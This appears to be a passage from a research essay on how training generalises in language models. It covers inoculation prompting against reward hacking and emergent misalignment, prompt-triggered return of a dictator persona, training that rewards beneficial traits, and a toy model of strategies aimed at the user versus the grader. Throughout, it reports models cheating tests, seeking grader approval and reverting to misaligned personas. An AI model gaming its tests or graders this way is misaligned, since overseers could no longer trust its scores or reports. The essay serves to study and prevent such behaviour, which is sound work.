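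When a test wrongly rewards a cheat, that is evidence that the reward is about the signal rather than about doing what the prompt requests. With the instruction added, the prompt requests the same thing the test rewards, so the cheat no longer distinguishes between the two. The model's prior then determines which one it learns, as it did with the thousand temperature readings.

A network may not contain such odds, but Tan and colleagues propose a similar mechanism. An instruction makes the answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Their other experiments support this:

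- A placebo prompt, which closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention that the code had errors, failed to prevent emergent misalignment.
- In one dataset, the code was insecure only when an odd string appeared in the prompt. Describing the model as malicious in general helped much less than describing it as malicious only when an unusual string appears.
- Some prompts worked only because of earlier training. The researchers first taught a model to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with that prompt, which now worked about as well as the plain sentence about Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capitals had a weaker effect.

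The experiment with Bob comes closest to testing entrenchment. The name had no connection with Spanish until the researchers created one, and that connection influenced what the model learned next.

Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a rough formula:

T(after, no instruction) = T(before, no instruction) + k × [T* − T(before, with instruction)]

T is how strongly the model shows a trait, and "before" and "after" refer to training. T* is the level of the trait that training rewards, and k is how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose every training example cheats, so T* is 100%. Suppose also that before training, the model cheats 5% of the time, and that k is 0.9.

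| Instruction in the training prompts | Cheating it causes before training | Predicted cheating after training, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to cheating | 5% | 90.5% |
| Weak request to cheat | 40% | 59% |
| Strong request to cheat | 90% | 14% |

If a prompt already produces the unwanted behaviour, training has little to add. In four settings, prompts that elicited more of the behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The formula also predicts a failure that Wichers and colleagues observed. They wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness, so they asked for playful responses during training. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so the model learned neither.

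The formula can't be the whole explanation. It predicts no benefit from prompts that don't make the untrained model cheat, but the prompts helped even though none of them made the untrained Qwen 2 cheat. Small changes in wording also mattered more than their meaning would suggest. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with users' wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

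### Misbehaviour that returns with a familiar prompt

A third hypothesis also fits the altered training data: "misbehave when the prompt looks like this one". Every example contains the instruction, so the data can't show whether the model is following a request or reacting to certain words.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that models often learn something like the third hypothesis. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched a dictator's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. When asked its name in the format of the biographical answers, the model claimed to be the dictator 31% of the time. Copies trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was restored. Telling these copies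 never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be the dictator and others did so 90% of the time.

If these copies had learned to do what people ask, telling them not to adopt the persona wouldn't have triggered it. They reacted partly to the form of the prompt. But when the researchers used a different instruction for the same persona, the persona returned only with prompts very close to that instruction.

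Something like the inborn sense of similarity that Quine attributed to people may determine which prompts bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the network's internal activity under different prompts. The closer this activity was to the activity under the training instruction, the more of the suppressed behaviour returned. Similarity of internal activity predicted this return better than similarity of wording did.

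An invented word may not be a safer label, even though it has no history of use in human text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests one that marks a "quarantine" environment. Models often still misbehaved when the prompt was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied a lot between training runs.

The problem seems smaller in conditions closer to reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction to do so. When they restored the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Harmless or opposite prompts no longer had any effect on the copy trained on its own answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training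 data also helped. The rate under the restored instruction was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. The reasoning may include an explicit statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the model a harmless explanation for answering wrongly.

This may be why the method did well in Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, which used reinforcement learning with reasoning throughout. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The Anthropic researchers think that pretraining links cheating with being a bad character in general, and that permission to cheat breaks the link. They didn't restore the training instruction in their tests, so the figure doesn't measure how much misbehaviour a prompt resembling it could bring back.

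### Rewarding good behaviour in a few settings

If bad behaviour can spread from code to conversation through a shared concept, good behaviour might spread the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They had a language model write realistic conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the response.

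Two models received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but one trained only on standard tasks while the other spent 5% of its training on the new conversations. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406. The second also did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and related qualities, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

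Two further experiments make it less likely that the model improved only because its training resembled the tests. When the 5% covered only health, the model improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of cheating in code. When the 5% left out health and science, the model improved on nine of ten health tests.

Rewards for honest answers about health fit the hypotheses "be honest about health" and "be honest" equally well. The model seems to have projected the wider predicate, in line with Goodman's rule, since people apply "honest" to every subject and hardly ever use a version restricted to health. But "satisfy a grader who checks for honesty" fits those rewards too. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment tests, so better scores can't rule this out. A more direct test would be to apply their method, which implants opposite beliefs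 about the grader, to both of OpenAI's models.

In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open models. OpenAI hadn't released its data, so they wrote their own. Training GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, improved its traits in new fields, raised its scores on alignment tests and made it harder to push into a bad persona. Two newer models from other developers showed much weaker effects. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data weren't good enough to improve those models, which also had less room for improvement.

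The starting model may also affect how widely training generalises. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* finds that GPT-OSS models generalise cheating from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models do. Redwood's training on hackable tests also changed gpt-oss-120b far more than Kimi K2.5. If GPT-OSS models generalise unusually widely from any training, good or bad, then success with GPT-OSS-20B is weak evidence about other models.

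### How a small lead grows

The toy model from Geodesic shows how the starting model could matter even when the reward is indifferent. Each strategy has an adjustable score, and a higher score makes the strategy more probable. An update changes the score of strategy i by

step size × pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

where pᵢ is the strategy's probability and rᵢ its reward.

Suppose a model tries to do what the user wants in 6% of its attempts and tries to satisfy the grader in 4%. Both strategies earn a reward of 1. The other 90% of attempts fail and earn 0, so the average reward is 0.1. The first push is 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 for the user strategy and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 for the grader strategy. Following the formula in very small steps gives these shares:

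| Failed attempts | Aimed at the user | Aimed at the grader | Odds for the user strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 1% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 12 to 1 |

Training multiplies the odds by eight, whereas Bayes' rule would have kept them at 1.5 to 1, because both strategies predict the rewards equally well. The odds wouldn't have moved in training either if these two strategies, which earn the same reward, had been the only ones. But some attempts fail, and both strategies gain share from the failing attempts, with the more common strategy gaining faster. If the initial shares were swapped, the grader strategy would win by the same margin, and the reward curve would look identical.

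The result depends on the update rule. One that multiplied each strategy's probability by a factor based only on its reward would leave the odds unchanged. Geodesic presents the model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

An early lead for honest work is less secure when cheating gets more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can always get full reward by cheating. If it starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 90% failures, honest work gets a push of 0.065 and cheating 0.009, so honest work spreads first. Once the failures are gone and attempts are 99% honest and 1% cheating, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts average only 0.8, so their push becomes negative, and with enough further training cheating takes over.

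Chance also matters, because real training works from small samples of attempts. If 1% of attempts cheat, a batch of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs happened to sample cheating early and learned it, even from starting points where the smooth calculation ended in honest work. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 training runs of one small language model that all ended up somewhat different, though that model also chose its own rewards.

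Geodesic proposes a test in which researchers teach a language model a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its reasoning. They would vary how often the model does this before reinforcement learning and measure how often it does it afterwards.

### Pretraining also teaches what a grader is

Human text contains a great deal about pleasing examiners as well as about doing what people want. It covers exams, inspections, software tests and students who learn only what will be tested. More recent text also covers AI systems that cheat their graders. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the worry that training on such text leads models to predict that AI systems will behave badly, and then to behave badly themselves. Both "what the user wants" and "what gets a good mark" are well entrenched, so neither overrides the other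 under Goodman's rule.

Inoculation even uses the concept of a grader. One of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues used says that the model's code will be judged on whether it passes the test below, which would mean little to a model that had never read about judging or tests. Inoculation also can't correct a model that already favours its grader. A request to cheat makes the two hypotheses predict the same answer, so the odds between them stay the same. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, might write the same programs under such a request and still favour its grader just as much.

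But a model can have a concept of a grader without acting on it. Turner's robot knew that a button produced its reward and still put away trash. A model's behavior depends on which concept it habitually uses when it starts a task, and developers can influence that before reinforcement learning begins. In the toy model, a shift from 4% to 6% of initial attempts was enough to reverse the outcome when the grader was accurate. If the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, a better start may only delay the change.

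Differences in starting habits might also help explain why o3 became more sensitive to its grader while vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. Before reinforcement learning, researchers could count how often Olmo considers its grader and fine-tune copies to do so more often. They could then test whether the same rewards produce a reward-seeker.
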